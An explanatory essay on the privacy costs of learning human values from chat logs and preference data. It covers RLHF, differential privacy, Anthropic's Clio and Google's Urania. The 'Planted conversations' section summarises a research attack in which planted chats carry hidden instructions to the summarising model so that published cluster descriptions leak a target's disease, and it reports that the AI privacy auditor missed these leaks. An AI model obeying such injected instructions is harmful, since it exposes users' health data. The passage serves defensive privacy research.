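# Privacy costs of learning human values from large-scale behavioural data

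## What preference data is and what it reveals about people

Preference data are records of which AI answers, outcomes or values people favour. Developers use them to train and evaluate AI systems, mainly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model first trains on a vast body of text by predicting the next word, and at that stage it continues text rather than answering questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a model at this stage is given half a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues with executive orders, gambling law and calendar trivia. After further training, partly on people's preferences, a model gives the name and the dates in office and stops.

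People differ in what they prefer, so it matters whose preferences a model learns from. The developer of a model that serves a whole country has reason to want data from people who match the country's population in age, religion, region and health. The closeness of this match is called representativeness. Checking it requires knowing these traits of the people who provide the data, and improving it usually means collecting data from more people. Developers therefore may not be able to gather representative preference data without invasive surveillance. National statistical agencies have long worked on a similar problem, because they publish figures about whole populations while promising not to reveal information about any individual. Much of the vocabulary below comes from them.

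### One record, followed through training

In an invented example, a woman tells an AI system that she takes lithium for bipolar disorder and that her union is about to strike, and asks whether she will lose her health insurance if she walks out. The system shows her two answers that set out the same law. Answer A also tells her how to apply to the union's hardship fund, while answer B suggests she consider staying at work. She picks A. The record also includes the profile she filled in when she signed up, which gives her sex, her age (47), her job as a nurse, her Catholic religion and her postcode.

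Her click on A is the preference label, the part of the record that shows which option she chose. Developers have two standard ways to use it.

The older one is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first trains a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a score that predicts what people would choose. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of a choice depends only on the difference between two scores. For a prompt $x$ and a score $r$,

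$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the formula predicts that people pick A about 69% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made more probable. Then the language model writes new answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the scores only approximate human judgment and a model optimized too strongly for them ends up exploiting their errors.

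Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, drops the reward model and trains the language model on the labels themselves. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, describe each training example as a triplet: the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. For the nurse's record the quantity to minimise is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(A\mid x)}{\pi_0(A\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(B\mid x)}{\pi_0(B\mid x)}\right),$$

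where $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave before this training began, and $\beta$ controls how far it may move. The quantity shrinks as A gains probability relative to B.

In their standard form, both methods need only the prompt, the two answers and the order the rater put them in. They don't need profile details such as her age, religion or postcode. Developers keep these details, which are the most identifying part of the record, to find out who the raters are and whether they resemble the population.

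### What each part gives away

The nurse wrote her illness, her medicine and her union membership in the prompt, so nobody has to infer them. Yet most research on private preference training does not try to protect the prompt. In *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) treat prompts and answers as public and only the labels as private. Jiang and colleagues do the same, and point to a summarisation dataset that used public Reddit posts as prompts. This assumption is reasonable when hired raters judge text they are given, but it fails for the nurse and anyone else who brings their own question. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had their paid workers write the messages too, on any topic they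 liked.

The choice is less direct, but picking A over B hints at sympathy with the strike. Jiang and colleagues warn that choices on political or ethical prompts can expose a person's beliefs or group membership, which could lead to harassment or discrimination at work. Zhang and colleagues note that an adviser who rates investment recommendations may reveal a strategy and an appetite for risk. Many choices reveal nothing of the kind. Liu and colleagues use a real record in which someone asked who the president of South Africa was and preferred the answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa to the one naming Jacob Zuma.

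A single label is also weak evidence about the person who gave it. The nurse may have liked A because it was shorter. Bai and colleagues found that their own researchers agreed with their paid workers on only about 63% of comparisons, so chance probably has a large effect on any one choice. But people rarely give only one label. In the same project, roughly 20 prolific workers produced about 80% of the data. If that share held across all of the roughly 162,000 comparisons the project reports, each of them made about 6,500 choices on average, enough for the effects of chance to average out.

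The profile ties all of this to a person. It contains no name, but gender, postcode and full date of birth are together enough to single out most Americans, as Near and Darais (2023) recount in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*. (The paper was a draft for NIST, the US standards institute, which issued the final version in March 2025.) The nurse is harder to identify because she gave her age rather than her birthday, but her job and religion make it easier.

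### Where the records come from

Developers can get such records in several ways, and the ways differ in how much they take from people beyond what those people set out to give. From least to most intrusive:

| Source | What the developer gets | What the person understands |
|---|---|---|
| Paid raters | Choices between answers, often on prompts the developer supplies | Rating is the job |
| Surveys | Answers to fixed questions, plus a profile | Which questions there are, and that skipping one is possible |
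| Interviews | Open-ended talk about a life and its reasons | That someone is listening, though not what will come up |
| Ratings in a product | A thumbs up or a choice, joined to the user's own conversation | That a rating went off, perhaps not what went with it |
| Full chat logs | Everything the user typed, including retries and abandoned attempts | That a tool is in use, seldom that it is a source of data on values |
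| Records from outside the product | Purchases, browsing or location, linked to the account | Often nothing |

The order is rough, since a long interview about a marriage can reveal more than a year of chats about spreadsheets. But there is a real break in the lower half of the table, between the answers that raters, survey respondents and interviewees give to questions and behavioural data, such as chat logs and outside records, which record what people do without anyone asking them a question. Ratings in a product fall between the two. Lambert shows ChatGPT offering a user two answers to choose from, and describes how image generators such as Midjourney train on which picture the customer selects. In both cases the person answers a question, but about a prompt they wrote for their own purposes.

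Paid raters are the least intrusive source, but they may not be representative. Twenty prolific workers cannot stand in for a population, and Bai and colleagues had restricted their main pool to experienced workers in the United States because data quality fell when they recruited more widely. Lambert also questions whether professional raters express their own values, since they work from detailed instructions and may be reporting those instead. Serious collection from raters costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. The company already has chat logs, which come from far more people, so anyone who wants representative data has a reason to prefer the more intrusive sources further down the table.

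Bai and colleagues warned in 2022 that an organisation that builds its alignment data from its users' data may then cite those users' privacy to justify keeping the data to itself. They called this an "ostensible" reason for secrecy, and argued that developers should keep alignment datasets separate from commercial data and share them openly. They released their own helpfulness comparisons. Four years later, Lambert could still name no open model whose makers had published all of its human preference data and the method of collecting it. Privacy may not be the reason, since cost and competition would also explain it. But outsiders who cannot see the data cannot check whom it represents, so an appeal to confidentiality can hide a badly skewed dataset as easily as it can protect the people whose data it contains.

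### Accuracy, representativeness, confidentiality

Statistical agencies balance three aims. Accuracy is how close a published figure is to the truth. Representativeness is how well the people in the data match the population. Confidentiality means that nobody can learn a particular person's answers from what the agency publishes.

Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people in one county whether a medical chatbot should discuss assisted dying with a terminally ill patient who raises it. Six hundred say yes, including all five Quakers in the group. The developer publishes the results by denomination to show that it heard from religious minorities. Anyone who knows that a Quaker neighbour took part can now tell that the neighbour said yes.

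The developer has several ways to fix this, each with a drawback. Suppression means withholding the Quaker row. Coarsening means publishing less detail, such as folding the Quakers into "other Christian" or rounding every count to the nearest ten. Both keep the neighbour's secret, but they also make the Quakers disappear from the results, which the developer wanted to avoid. Swapping means exchanging the records of similar households in different places before making the tables, so a Quaker in this county's table may live in another county. The developer can also add a small random number to every count. A shift of two makes little difference to a count of 600, but it can change five Quakers in favour out of five to three, or to an impossible seven.

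The developer could also recruit 200 more Quakers. This would make the figure for them more accurate and expose each of them less directly, but the developer would then have to make a list of members of a religious minority and keep it safe.

Releasing only large totals does not solve the problem either. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes a two-question attack on a medical database. The attacker asks how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it. Both answers are large, but the difference between them shows whether X has the trait. In the county survey, if the total is 600 on Monday and 601 on Tuesday, after one more person has joined, the two totals together reveal that person's answer.

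### Differential privacy

Differential privacy mathematically limits what such attacks can extract. It requires that any published result be nearly as likely with or without a given person's data. NIST notes that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used it.

Let $M$ be a procedure with some chance in it, such as "count the yes answers and add a random number". Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

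$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how far apart the two probabilities can be. At 0.1, one person's data can make a result at most about 11% more likely. At 1, it can make the result up to 2.7 times as likely, and at 10, about 22,000 times, which is a weak guarantee. A smaller epsilon means stronger privacy and more noise. Near and Darais report a consensus that values up to 1 protect people well in most cases. They also report that many real deployments have used values between 1 and 20, and that experiments at the upper end of that range have not always found meaningful protection.

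Epsilon adds up across analyses. Ten analyses of the same data, each with an epsilon of 0.1, have a combined epsilon of at most 1, so this limit rises each time a developer reuses the same labels. Many methods for training large models use a looser version of the definition that adds a small number $\delta$ to the right-hand side of the inequality. Near and Darais are wary of this version because, if $\delta$ is larger than one divided by the number of people in the data, a procedure that publishes the whole record of a randomly chosen person can still satisfy it.

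Differential privacy covers only what follows from a person's own data. Dwork and Roth give the example of a smoker whose insurance premium rises after a study shows that smoking causes cancer. The study would have found the same thing without him, so by this definition it did not violate his privacy. Likewise, if published figures show that nearly all nurses side with strikers, a hospital can infer that a particular nurse probably does too, even if she never rated anything. Some people will feel that this definition leaves out part of what they wanted from privacy.

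Where the noise is added also matters. Under central privacy, people give their true answers to a trusted holder, who adds noise to the results before releasing them. Under local privacy, noise is added before the data leave the person, so the holder never has the true answers. Central privacy needs less noise for the same epsilon, but its guarantee depends on the holder. Near and Darais point out that a leak of the raw data cancels the guarantee completely.

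The oldest local method predates the definition by four decades. Warner proposed it in *Randomized Response* in 1965 to stop people from lying to interviewers or refusing to answer. Out of the interviewer's sight, the respondent spins a spinner that points to group A with a known probability and to group B otherwise, then reports only whether it points to their own group. Retellings usually replace the spinner with a coin, as OpenDP's *Randomized Response Surveys* does. In the common coin version, respondents answer truthfully if the first toss is heads. If it is tails, they toss again and answer yes or no according to the second toss. A recorded yes may come from the coin, so it doesn't prove that the respondent's true answer is yes, but the analyst can still estimate the total. If 60% of people would truthfully say yes, about 55% of recorded answers will be yes (30% from truthful answers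 and 25% from second tosses), and the analyst can work backwards from 55 to 60. This coin version has an epsilon of about 1.1.

The three aims may not always compete. Warner thought people would answer more honestly if they revealed less, in which case confidentiality would improve accuracy. He added that whether they would cooperate had to be tested by experiment.

The last distinction is how much of a person's data the guarantee covers. Label-level privacy protects a single preference label. Jiang and colleagues define it as the requirement that reversing the choice in one record lead to nearly the same results, and *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023) applies it to training reward models. Person-level privacy protects everything one person contributed. Near and Darais show the difference with taxi data, where protecting each trip separately still leaves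 a passenger's home address exposed because the passenger goes there every night.

Zhang and colleagues raise the same objection to RLHF, where one person typically gives many labels. Suppose a developer flips labels at random with epsilon set to 1. If a person gives one label, their true choice is kept 73% of the time. To protect someone who gives 100 labels by the same method, the developer has to divide epsilon by 100, and each true choice is then kept 50.25% of the time, barely more often than by a coin toss. Zhang and colleagues instead average each person's contributions before adding noise, which loses much less information but requires an identifier in the file to link each person's labels. Their method protects all of a person's labels, but neither it nor the other label schemes protect the prompts, so the nurse's mention of lithium remains readable.

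### Four positions

One position is that companies should learn from their users' behaviour internally, since they already hold the chats and can keep them under their own controls. Another is that they should add calibrated noise and accept the loss of accuracy, as the US Census Bureau did with its 2020 count. A third is that figures should stay exact, and privacy should be protected by publishing less detail or by giving only vetted researchers access to the full records. The fourth is that developers should not use behavioural data, and should instead survey a well-chosen sample of people who have agreed to take part.

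Methods for learning human values from data differ on what to give up and on who may hold the raw records. Learning from behaviour requires people to trust the company that holds their records. Adding noise loses some accuracy, and using coarse tables loses detail about small groups. A sample of people who consent is small and leaves out anyone who declines.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. If outsiders can easily identify people in data without names, then removing names from chat logs protects no one. If adding noise barely worsens the results of preference training, the main objection to it no longer holds, unless the harm falls mostly on small groups. And if millions of chat logs describe a population no better than a few thousand survey answers, the case for collecting them is weak even without privacy concerns. What people have consented to, what the law permits and what the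 public will tolerate are harder to measure, and they affect every part of the disagreement.

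## The case for learning from users' behaviour inside the company

A survey can only cover situations its writer thought of. The writer would probably not think of the nurse's question about whether she would lose the insurance that pays for her lithium if she joined a strike. But people bring questions like hers to chatbots every day, in many languages, and they react to the answers by rephrasing, arguing, pasting in a corrected draft or leaving. This takes no time beyond what they meant to spend. The company already has the records, because its servers had to process each message to answer it. On this view, the company should study these records on its own machines, without anyone reading the chats, before it sends out questionnaires that ask people for their religion and health again.

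Surveys have faults too. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of how people make images with the Gemini chatbot, lists small samples, short questionnaires, faulty memory and, increasingly, chatbots that fill in the answers on survey panels.

### From choices to preferences

The idea that behaviour is good evidence of preference comes from economics. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that a shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another has revealed that she prefers the first. Inverse reinforcement learning, which the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed in 1998, applies this idea to machines. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward, while the inverse version infers from behaviour a reward that would explain it. In *Human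 Compatible* (2019), Russell made the idea a design principle, arguing that a machine should begin uncertain about what people want and treat their behaviour as the ultimate source of information about it. Chats are among the richest records of behaviour that an AI company has, though the principle doesn't require the company to store them.

Suppose a person follows a policy $\pi$, a rule for what to do in each state $s$. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward $R$ under which no other policy $\pi'$ would have done better:

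$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)\Big] \quad \text{for every } \pi',$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The trouble is that many rewards pass this test. A reward of zero in every state passes it for any behaviour whatever, as Andrew Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000. Researchers therefore have to add assumptions, commonly that people make mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones. With two options, the usual version of this assumption gives the Bradley-Terry formula, so RLHF already infers a reward from choices.

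In RLHF, the developer knows which two answers the rater compared, but a chat log mostly doesn't show the alternatives a user had in mind. If a nurse closes the window after one answer, she may be satisfied, she may have given up, or her shift may have started. People also disagree about whether behaviour shows what people value at all, but even someone who thinks it does needs a way to read millions of ambiguous chats without exposing the people who wrote them.

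### How Clio works

The best-documented attempt comes from Anthropic. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system in which Claude reads the chats so that employees don't have to. (Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights.) The nurse's chat would pass through it like this:

1. Clio draws a random sample of chats from the free and paid consumer versions of Claude, leaving out business customers. For a general picture of use, the sample was 1,000,000 chats from one week in October 2024. For a comparison of languages it was 2,281,911 chats from the following three weeks.
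2. A small, cheap Claude model answers set questions about each chat, such as what the user wanted. Each answer is called a facet. Simple facets, such as the number of messages, need no model.
3. The same instruction tells the model to leave out names, places, phone numbers, email addresses and all proper nouns, and to write at most two sentences. The nurse's chat might become "The user asked whether joining a strike would end their health insurance." The instruction doesn't mention illness, so her bipolar disorder may or may not survive this step.
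4. A second program turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, placed so that summaries with similar meanings lie close together. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups neighbours into clusters.
5. Clio discards any cluster with too few chats or too few separate accounts. For each remaining one, a larger Claude model looks at 50 summaries from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside it, and writes a title and a short description, again under orders to omit private details.
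6. Another Claude model reads each description, scores its privacy from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and removes those that contain private information. A score of 3, the lowest acceptable one, means that the details might narrow the field to a few thousand people.

At the end of the process, an analyst would see something like "Explain employment rights during industrial disputes" and a count. Processing 100,000 chats costs about $49.

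Clio also seems to sort chats well. Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages, on topics they had fixed beforehand, and Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category. Accuracy was lowest in Georgian, at nearly 93%. In real chats, Clio found thousands of clusters, including requests for Claude to run a tabletop role-playing game and to interpret dreams. Elderly care came up more often in Japanese and Chinese chats than in others. This is good evidence that behaviour covers topics no survey writer would foresee.

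To test privacy, the Claude auditor scored material from three stages of the process. About 10% of raw chats scored 1 or 2, meaning they contained private information. After the first summaries, the share fell to about 1.5%. Nearly all of the final cluster descriptions scored 5, a few scored 4 and none scored lower. (The text of the paper gives the sample as 5,000 chats, while its list of experiments gives 25,000.) The auditor was right on 98% of 1,237 examples, about half of which the researchers had altered to include invented private details. These are good results for accidental leaks, but the test did not cover deliberate attempts to make the system leak.

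Some of the protection is also optional. Anthropic tells users that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations when they study broad patterns of use. But when the company looks for abuse, it switches off the minimum cluster size and the audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. Anthropic has good reasons for this, and Tamkin and colleagues report that it exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam. The raw chats remain stored, however, and the privacy of the nurse's chat depends on which version of Clio Anthropic runs.

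Clio counts topics and does not train anything, but its results can guide training. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic staff on how they used it to stop Claude refusing harmless requests. They looked at the topics Clio had found, hired people to write new examples on those topics, and generated more by machine. This was Anthropic's practice before it revised its consumer terms in August 2025. Users' behaviour determined the topics of the training data, but none of their words went into it. This is probably the most attractive version of the position, since each user adds no more than one to a count. However, the preferences in the data about what makes a good answer come from the paid writers and the machine generation, not from users.

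### What the chats revealed about values

Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) went further, using Clio's methods to look for values directly. The study began with 700,000 consumer chats from one week in February 2025. A model filtered out those that were mainly about facts, which left 308,210 (44%). Claude then listed the values present in each.

The study's best-known figure, 3,307, is the number of distinct values that Claude showed, such as helpfulness (in 23% of the chats), professionalism (23%) and transparency (17%). Huang and colleagues counted a value as Claude's if a response stated or implied it. For example, when a user complains about a badly defined job and Claude suggests reshaping the role, they count this as Claude valuing personal agency. They cite Samuelson for inferring values from choices in this way.

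To respect privacy, "Values in the Wild" recorded a user's value only if the user had stated it, and did not infer values from users' behaviour. In the paper's example, a user choosing between a resort and a campground for a family reunion says that everyone should come and that the reunion should strengthen family bonds. The method records "family bonds" but not a concern for relatives with less money, though the user had mentioned the difference in cost. It found 2,483 human values, but 55% of the chats contained none, and the most common, authenticity, appeared in 3.8%. Authenticity came up most in chats about marketing copy, fiction and job applications, so many of these users were probably describing how they wanted a text to sound. The same is probably true of efficiency and clarity, the next most common values.

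The largest published study of values in chats inferred the AI's values from its behaviour but chose not to infer users' values in the same way. A developer who wanted to learn more about them would have to infer what users had not said, which is more invasive and may not work. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns researchers against such inferences. If they ask the tool for each user's attitude to running, based on anything in the chat that hints at underlying preferences, Claude will assign an attitude to every user. It may infer that a user who wants book recommendations dislikes running because readers prefer to sit still. Anthropic adds that it had checked the tool's accuracy on questions about topics but not on judgments about users' emotional states.

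Anthropic concedes that such mistakes are hard to catch because no one can read the underlying conversations. Its outside partners, who now receive some of the tool's results, tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats. Some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude chats, which are less casual. Here, confidentiality makes the results somewhat less accurate even though nobody has added any noise.

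### Planted conversations

*Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, March 2026) describes the first serious attack on the privacy of such a system. An outsider writes messages that resemble the target's and contain hidden instructions to the summarising model, then adds enough copies to the pool to reach the minimum cluster size. If the copies land in the same cluster as the target's chat, the published description may repeat what the target said.

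The attacker in the study knows the target's age, sex and one symptom, perhaps from a mutual friend, and wants to learn which disease the target has. The attacker also has a list of 47 possible diseases and knows which models the system uses and how large a cluster must be. They can open several accounts and read the published descriptions. Annamalai and colleagues tested the attack on a local copy of Anthropic's system, built from the published instructions, rather than on the live system. In each run, they added one of 100 artificial medical chats, the target, to 1,000 WildChat conversations.

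Much of the privacy loss happened at the first step. When the system used Claude models, 49% of the summaries that were supposed to contain no identifying information still included the disease, and 53% included the user's sex. A simple text search of the final descriptions found the right disease for 34% of targets, and a search aided by an AI model found it for 39%. Guessing from the age, sex and symptom alone was right 22% of the time.

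The more worrying version of the attack gives an answer only when it finds one in a description. With Claude models, it answered for 17% of targets and was right every time. The study's headline figure of 65% comes from a copy of the system that ran on Qwen, a family of Chinese open models that Anthropic never designed the instructions for. The attack also succeeded much less often with larger samples. With 100,000 chats in the pool and Claude models in the system, it succeeded for 2% of targets, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. Annamalai and colleagues reply that privacy has to hold for everyone in a dataset, including outliers, and that exposing even a handful of people usually counts as a serious breach.

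Clio's auditor, the last line of defence, flagged none of the 163 descriptions from which the attacker had already extracted the right disease. More than half received the top score of 5. The reasons it gave were that age and sex are common facts, the symptoms were generic, and no names appeared. Each point is true, but the attacker already knew whom to look for. This result also weakens Clio's original privacy test, in which the same kind of auditor scored the results.

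Anthropic argues that nobody could carry out this attack against the real system. In August 2026 it reported that a team at Imperial College London had spent two weeks trying to identify users from published clusters and had identified none. The team worked from finished results, so it did not test planted chats. Anthropic argues that an attacker wouldn't know when to plant chats or what question the study would cover, because it announces a study's dates only afterwards. The planted chats would then have to be picked in a random sample from a very large volume of traffic, and staff review every description before release.

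When a study samples only a small share of chats, an attack on one particular person would nearly always fail. If it draws one chat in a thousand, the attacker has to plant about 49,000 copies to get 49 into the sample. However many they plant, the target's own chat still has only one chance in a thousand of being included. Annamalai and colleagues answer that criminals already submit chats in huge numbers, and that a researcher involved in a study, or a friend of one, might know its design in advance. They also doubt that better filters will be enough. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially, which should help against accidental disclosure, but a determined attacker would only have to plant more copies. On this evidence, published clusters pose a very small risk to an ordinary Claude user, but this estimate relies on Anthropic's account of its own procedures and has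 no mathematical guarantee.

### Chat summaries with a mathematical guarantee

Differential privacy supplies such a limit. Its definition covers every possible dataset, including one full of planted chats, so the attacker's copies cannot make the target's chat count for more than epsilon allows. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a version of Clio on this basis at Google. (Peter Kairouz worked on both Urania and *Cliopatra*, so the attack's authors had some stake in the alternative.)

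Urania adds noise at each point where information about a single chat could leak. It chooses cluster centres with a noisy algorithm, adds noise to the size of each cluster, and drops clusters whose noisy size is too small. For each sampled chat, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise to the counts, and keeps the most frequent. The model that writes the final description receives only those keywords, so it cannot repeat the nurse's words, whatever instructions someone has planted.

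The price is high. Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public set of chats and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified Clio it also found. In the table, the epsilons of the separate steps are added together:

| Setting | Total epsilon | Topics found |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | no limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

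Even the setting that Liu and colleagues call high privacy is well above the value of 1 that Near and Darais give as the usual mark of good protection. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strongest. Much of the loss came from the noisy clustering, which put many centres where there were no chats. Liu and colleagues suspect that some kinds of conversation disappear systematically, but they could not tell which. For a developer who wants to hear from everyone, losing particular kinds of conversation is worse than losing some detail across all of them.

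However, when an AI judge compared descriptions of the same chat, it preferred the noisy version 62% to 70% of the time, perhaps because keywords make summaries tidier. This preference means little, because both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when the judge scored them separately for how well they described the chats.

Even a weak privacy guarantee helped against planted chats. Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania with an epsilon of 25, which is far too high for most purposes. With Claude models, the attacker's confident answers were right 48% of the time, compared with 100% against Clio, because the noise sometimes made the description include a disease that no chat had mentioned. At an epsilon of 50, the figure was 65% with Claude models and 100% with Qwen models.

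More recent work suggests that the privacy loss depends heavily on the questions asked. Tucker-Ray and colleagues applied Urania to 2.1 million Gemini chats from early 2026 in which people made or edited images. They sorted the chats into roughly 800 clusters and answered 21 yes-or-no questions about each chat, such as whether the user mentioned a person or wanted different lighting. Everything they published has a combined epsilon of at most 0.04, so including any one chat can make a given result at most about 4% more likely.

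Random sampling makes such small values easier to reach and the planted-chat attack harder, because a chat that probably isn't in the sample can't reveal much. If an analysis with an epsilon of 1 is run on a secret random sample of one chat in a hundred, its epsilon for the whole pool is about 0.017. A company with billions of chats can discard most of them and still have enough to analyse, whereas sampling a survey of 1,000 people at the same rate would leave about ten.

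Privacy protections still limited what Tucker-Ray and colleagues could learn. Noise made it impossible to compare the length and vocabulary of requests precisely, and they left out clusters of fewer than 50 chats. Their questions were also much simpler than asking what a person values. They mention two other private methods for summarising chats, both from 2026, so these limits may ease.

Both Google systems protect individual conversations rather than people. Someone with 100 chats in the Gemini data has an epsilon of up to 4, and the nurse, if she discusses her illness every week, is less well protected than someone who mentioned it once. Liu and colleagues describe protecting whole users as an open problem. They also note that their guarantee covers only the system's output. The company still holds the raw chats, which a thief or a dishonest employee could access.

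### Learning on the user's own device

Federated learning deals with that last problem by leaving the records where they are. The developer sends a copy of a model to many phones. Each phone trains its copy on its owner's data and sends back only the changes to the model's internal numbers, which the server averages. Google researchers introduced the method under this name in work published in 2017, and Google has used it to improve word suggestions on its phone keyboard. For preference data, the phone could train a small reward model on the answers its owner chose, so the record of the nurse's click on answer A would stay on her phone.

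The changes can reveal the data behind them, so developers still need noise, or encryption that lets the server see only the total. But person-level privacy becomes simpler because one phone is roughly one person. The developer can limit each phone's total contribution before adding noise, without the central file of linked labels that Zhang and colleagues' method requires.

The privacy gain from on-device training is smaller for a chatbot that runs on the company's servers, as the most capable ones do. The nurse's question has to reach the server to be answered, so on-device training would hide her ratings from the company but not her illness. The developer would also be unsure whom the model had learned from. Phones usually do this training only while they are charging, idle and on wifi, so the model would learn more from people with newer phones and a good connection at home. To correct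 for that, the developer would have to ask the phones' owners who they are.

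## The case for adding calibrated noise, as made in the census

Every ten years, the US Census Bureau records the age, sex, race and household of everyone it can find, and the law requires people to answer. It then publishes tables detailed enough for states to draw voting districts from census blocks, which averaged 29 people each in 2010. The Bureau protected the 2020 tables with differential privacy. This is probably the highest-stakes use of the method so far, since census figures shape every legislative district in the country and at least $675 billion a year in federal spending.

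### The legal duty

In *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*, Abowd and Hawes (2022) make the Census Bureau's case for adding calibrated noise. John Abowd was the Bureau's chief scientist and led the change. Before 1850, US marshals posted each household's answers in the town square. Today Title 13 of the US Code forbids the Bureau to publish anything that identifies a particular person's answers, and employees who disclose them face fines and prison. The National Archives will not open the 2020 records until April 2092, so the protection has to hold against databases and computers that don't exist yet.

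The Census Bureau has been publishing more and more statistics. It released about 150 billion from the 2010 count, roughly a hundred for every fact it had collected. Over the same period, companies and governments have built up their own files on named people, which an outsider can compare with the published tables. In 2010, 57% of the population had a combination of sex, age, race and ethnicity that nobody else in their block shared.

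### Too many accurate answers

Even tables that contain only totals can reveal individual records. Cynthia Dwork, who helped invent differential privacy, wrote *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026) with Abowd and five others to oppose a June 2026 government order that bans noise from the Bureau's statistics. The paper illustrates the problem with a county that has two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The agency never publishes a figure for a single company. With invented numbers, it reports 17 employees at the two companies in North Bend, 28 at the two in South Bend, 32 at the two breweries, and 20 at the two publicly owned companies, North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler.

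Adding 32 and 20 counts the North Bend brewery twice and the two South Bend companies once each. Subtracting South Bend's 28 leaves 24, so the North Bend brewery has 12 employees. The other three figures follow by subtraction.

In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that the problem is general and that small errors don't fix it. Suppose a database holds one yes-or-no fact about each of $n$ people. An attacker can ask how many people in any chosen group are a yes, and every answer is within $E$ of the truth. The attacker considers every possible database, discards each one whose counts differ from any answer by more than $E$, and picks any database that remains. The true database is never discarded, and any other that remains must be close to it. Consider the people whom the chosen database lists as yes but who are really no. The true count for this group is zero,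 so the answer is at most $E$, and the chosen database's count is at most $2E$. The same argument limits the opposite mistake, so the chosen database is wrong about at most $4E$ people. In a town of 10,000 with errors of up to 100, the attacker gets at least 96% of the records right.

That attack needs an impossible number of questions. Dinur and Nissim also found a fast attack that uses random questions, but not vastly more of them than there are people. It works when the errors are well below $\sqrt{n}$, which is 100 in this town. An agency can prevent this by answering fewer questions or by answering them less accurately. The theorem allows either, but it rules out publishing unlimited tables that are all nearly exact. The Bureau saw the danger when it reconstructed individual records from its own 2010 tables.

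Adding enough noise defeats this arithmetic. Changing each beer total by one would still leave the attacker with nearly the right answer, because a single company can change a total by 12 or 20. Calibrated noise is scaled to the largest difference that one respondent could make. A person changes a count of people by at most one, so an error of two or three can hide them.

### Why the Bureau chose differential privacy

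The Bureau considered suppression, heavier swapping and differential privacy. Suppression would have withheld most of the block figures that states need. Abowd and Hawes also explain that hiding one cell requires hiding others, so that nobody can work out the first by subtraction, and that this protection may fail when an agency later publishes a second set of tables.

Heavier swapping made the data too inaccurate. The Bureau had always swapped households of the same size, but at the rates it now needed, there weren't enough nearby households to pair. In a trial on 2010 data, swapping enough households to weaken the reconstruction attack produced an average error of 256 people in county counts of children. With differential privacy, the error was 10, and the attack identified fewer people than it did with swapping. The Bureau ran the comparison and chose the settings for both methods, and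 Abowd and Hawes accept that others could debate those choices. They also say that nobody tried the fuller use of synthetic data, partly because there was no time to develop it. The trial is therefore good evidence against heavy swapping, but weaker evidence that no other method could have matched differential privacy.

The other attraction of differential privacy was openness. Swapping protects people only while its details stay secret. Under differential privacy, the Bureau can publish its code and settings, everything except the random numbers, and outsiders can work out how much noise it added. The Bureau can also add up the privacy loss from every table it releases until 2092. Abowd and Hawes compare this accounting to the invention of double-entry bookkeeping. Nothing anyone later does with the published figures alone can increase the loss.

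### The 2020 system, step by step

Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, describe how the Bureau made the redistricting tables, the first detailed results of the count:

1. The Bureau sorts people into types by living quarters (8 kinds), voting age (2), Hispanic origin (2) and race (63 combinations). This makes 2,016 types in each of 5,892,698 blocks, or nearly 12 billion cells for 331 million people. Almost all the cells are empty.
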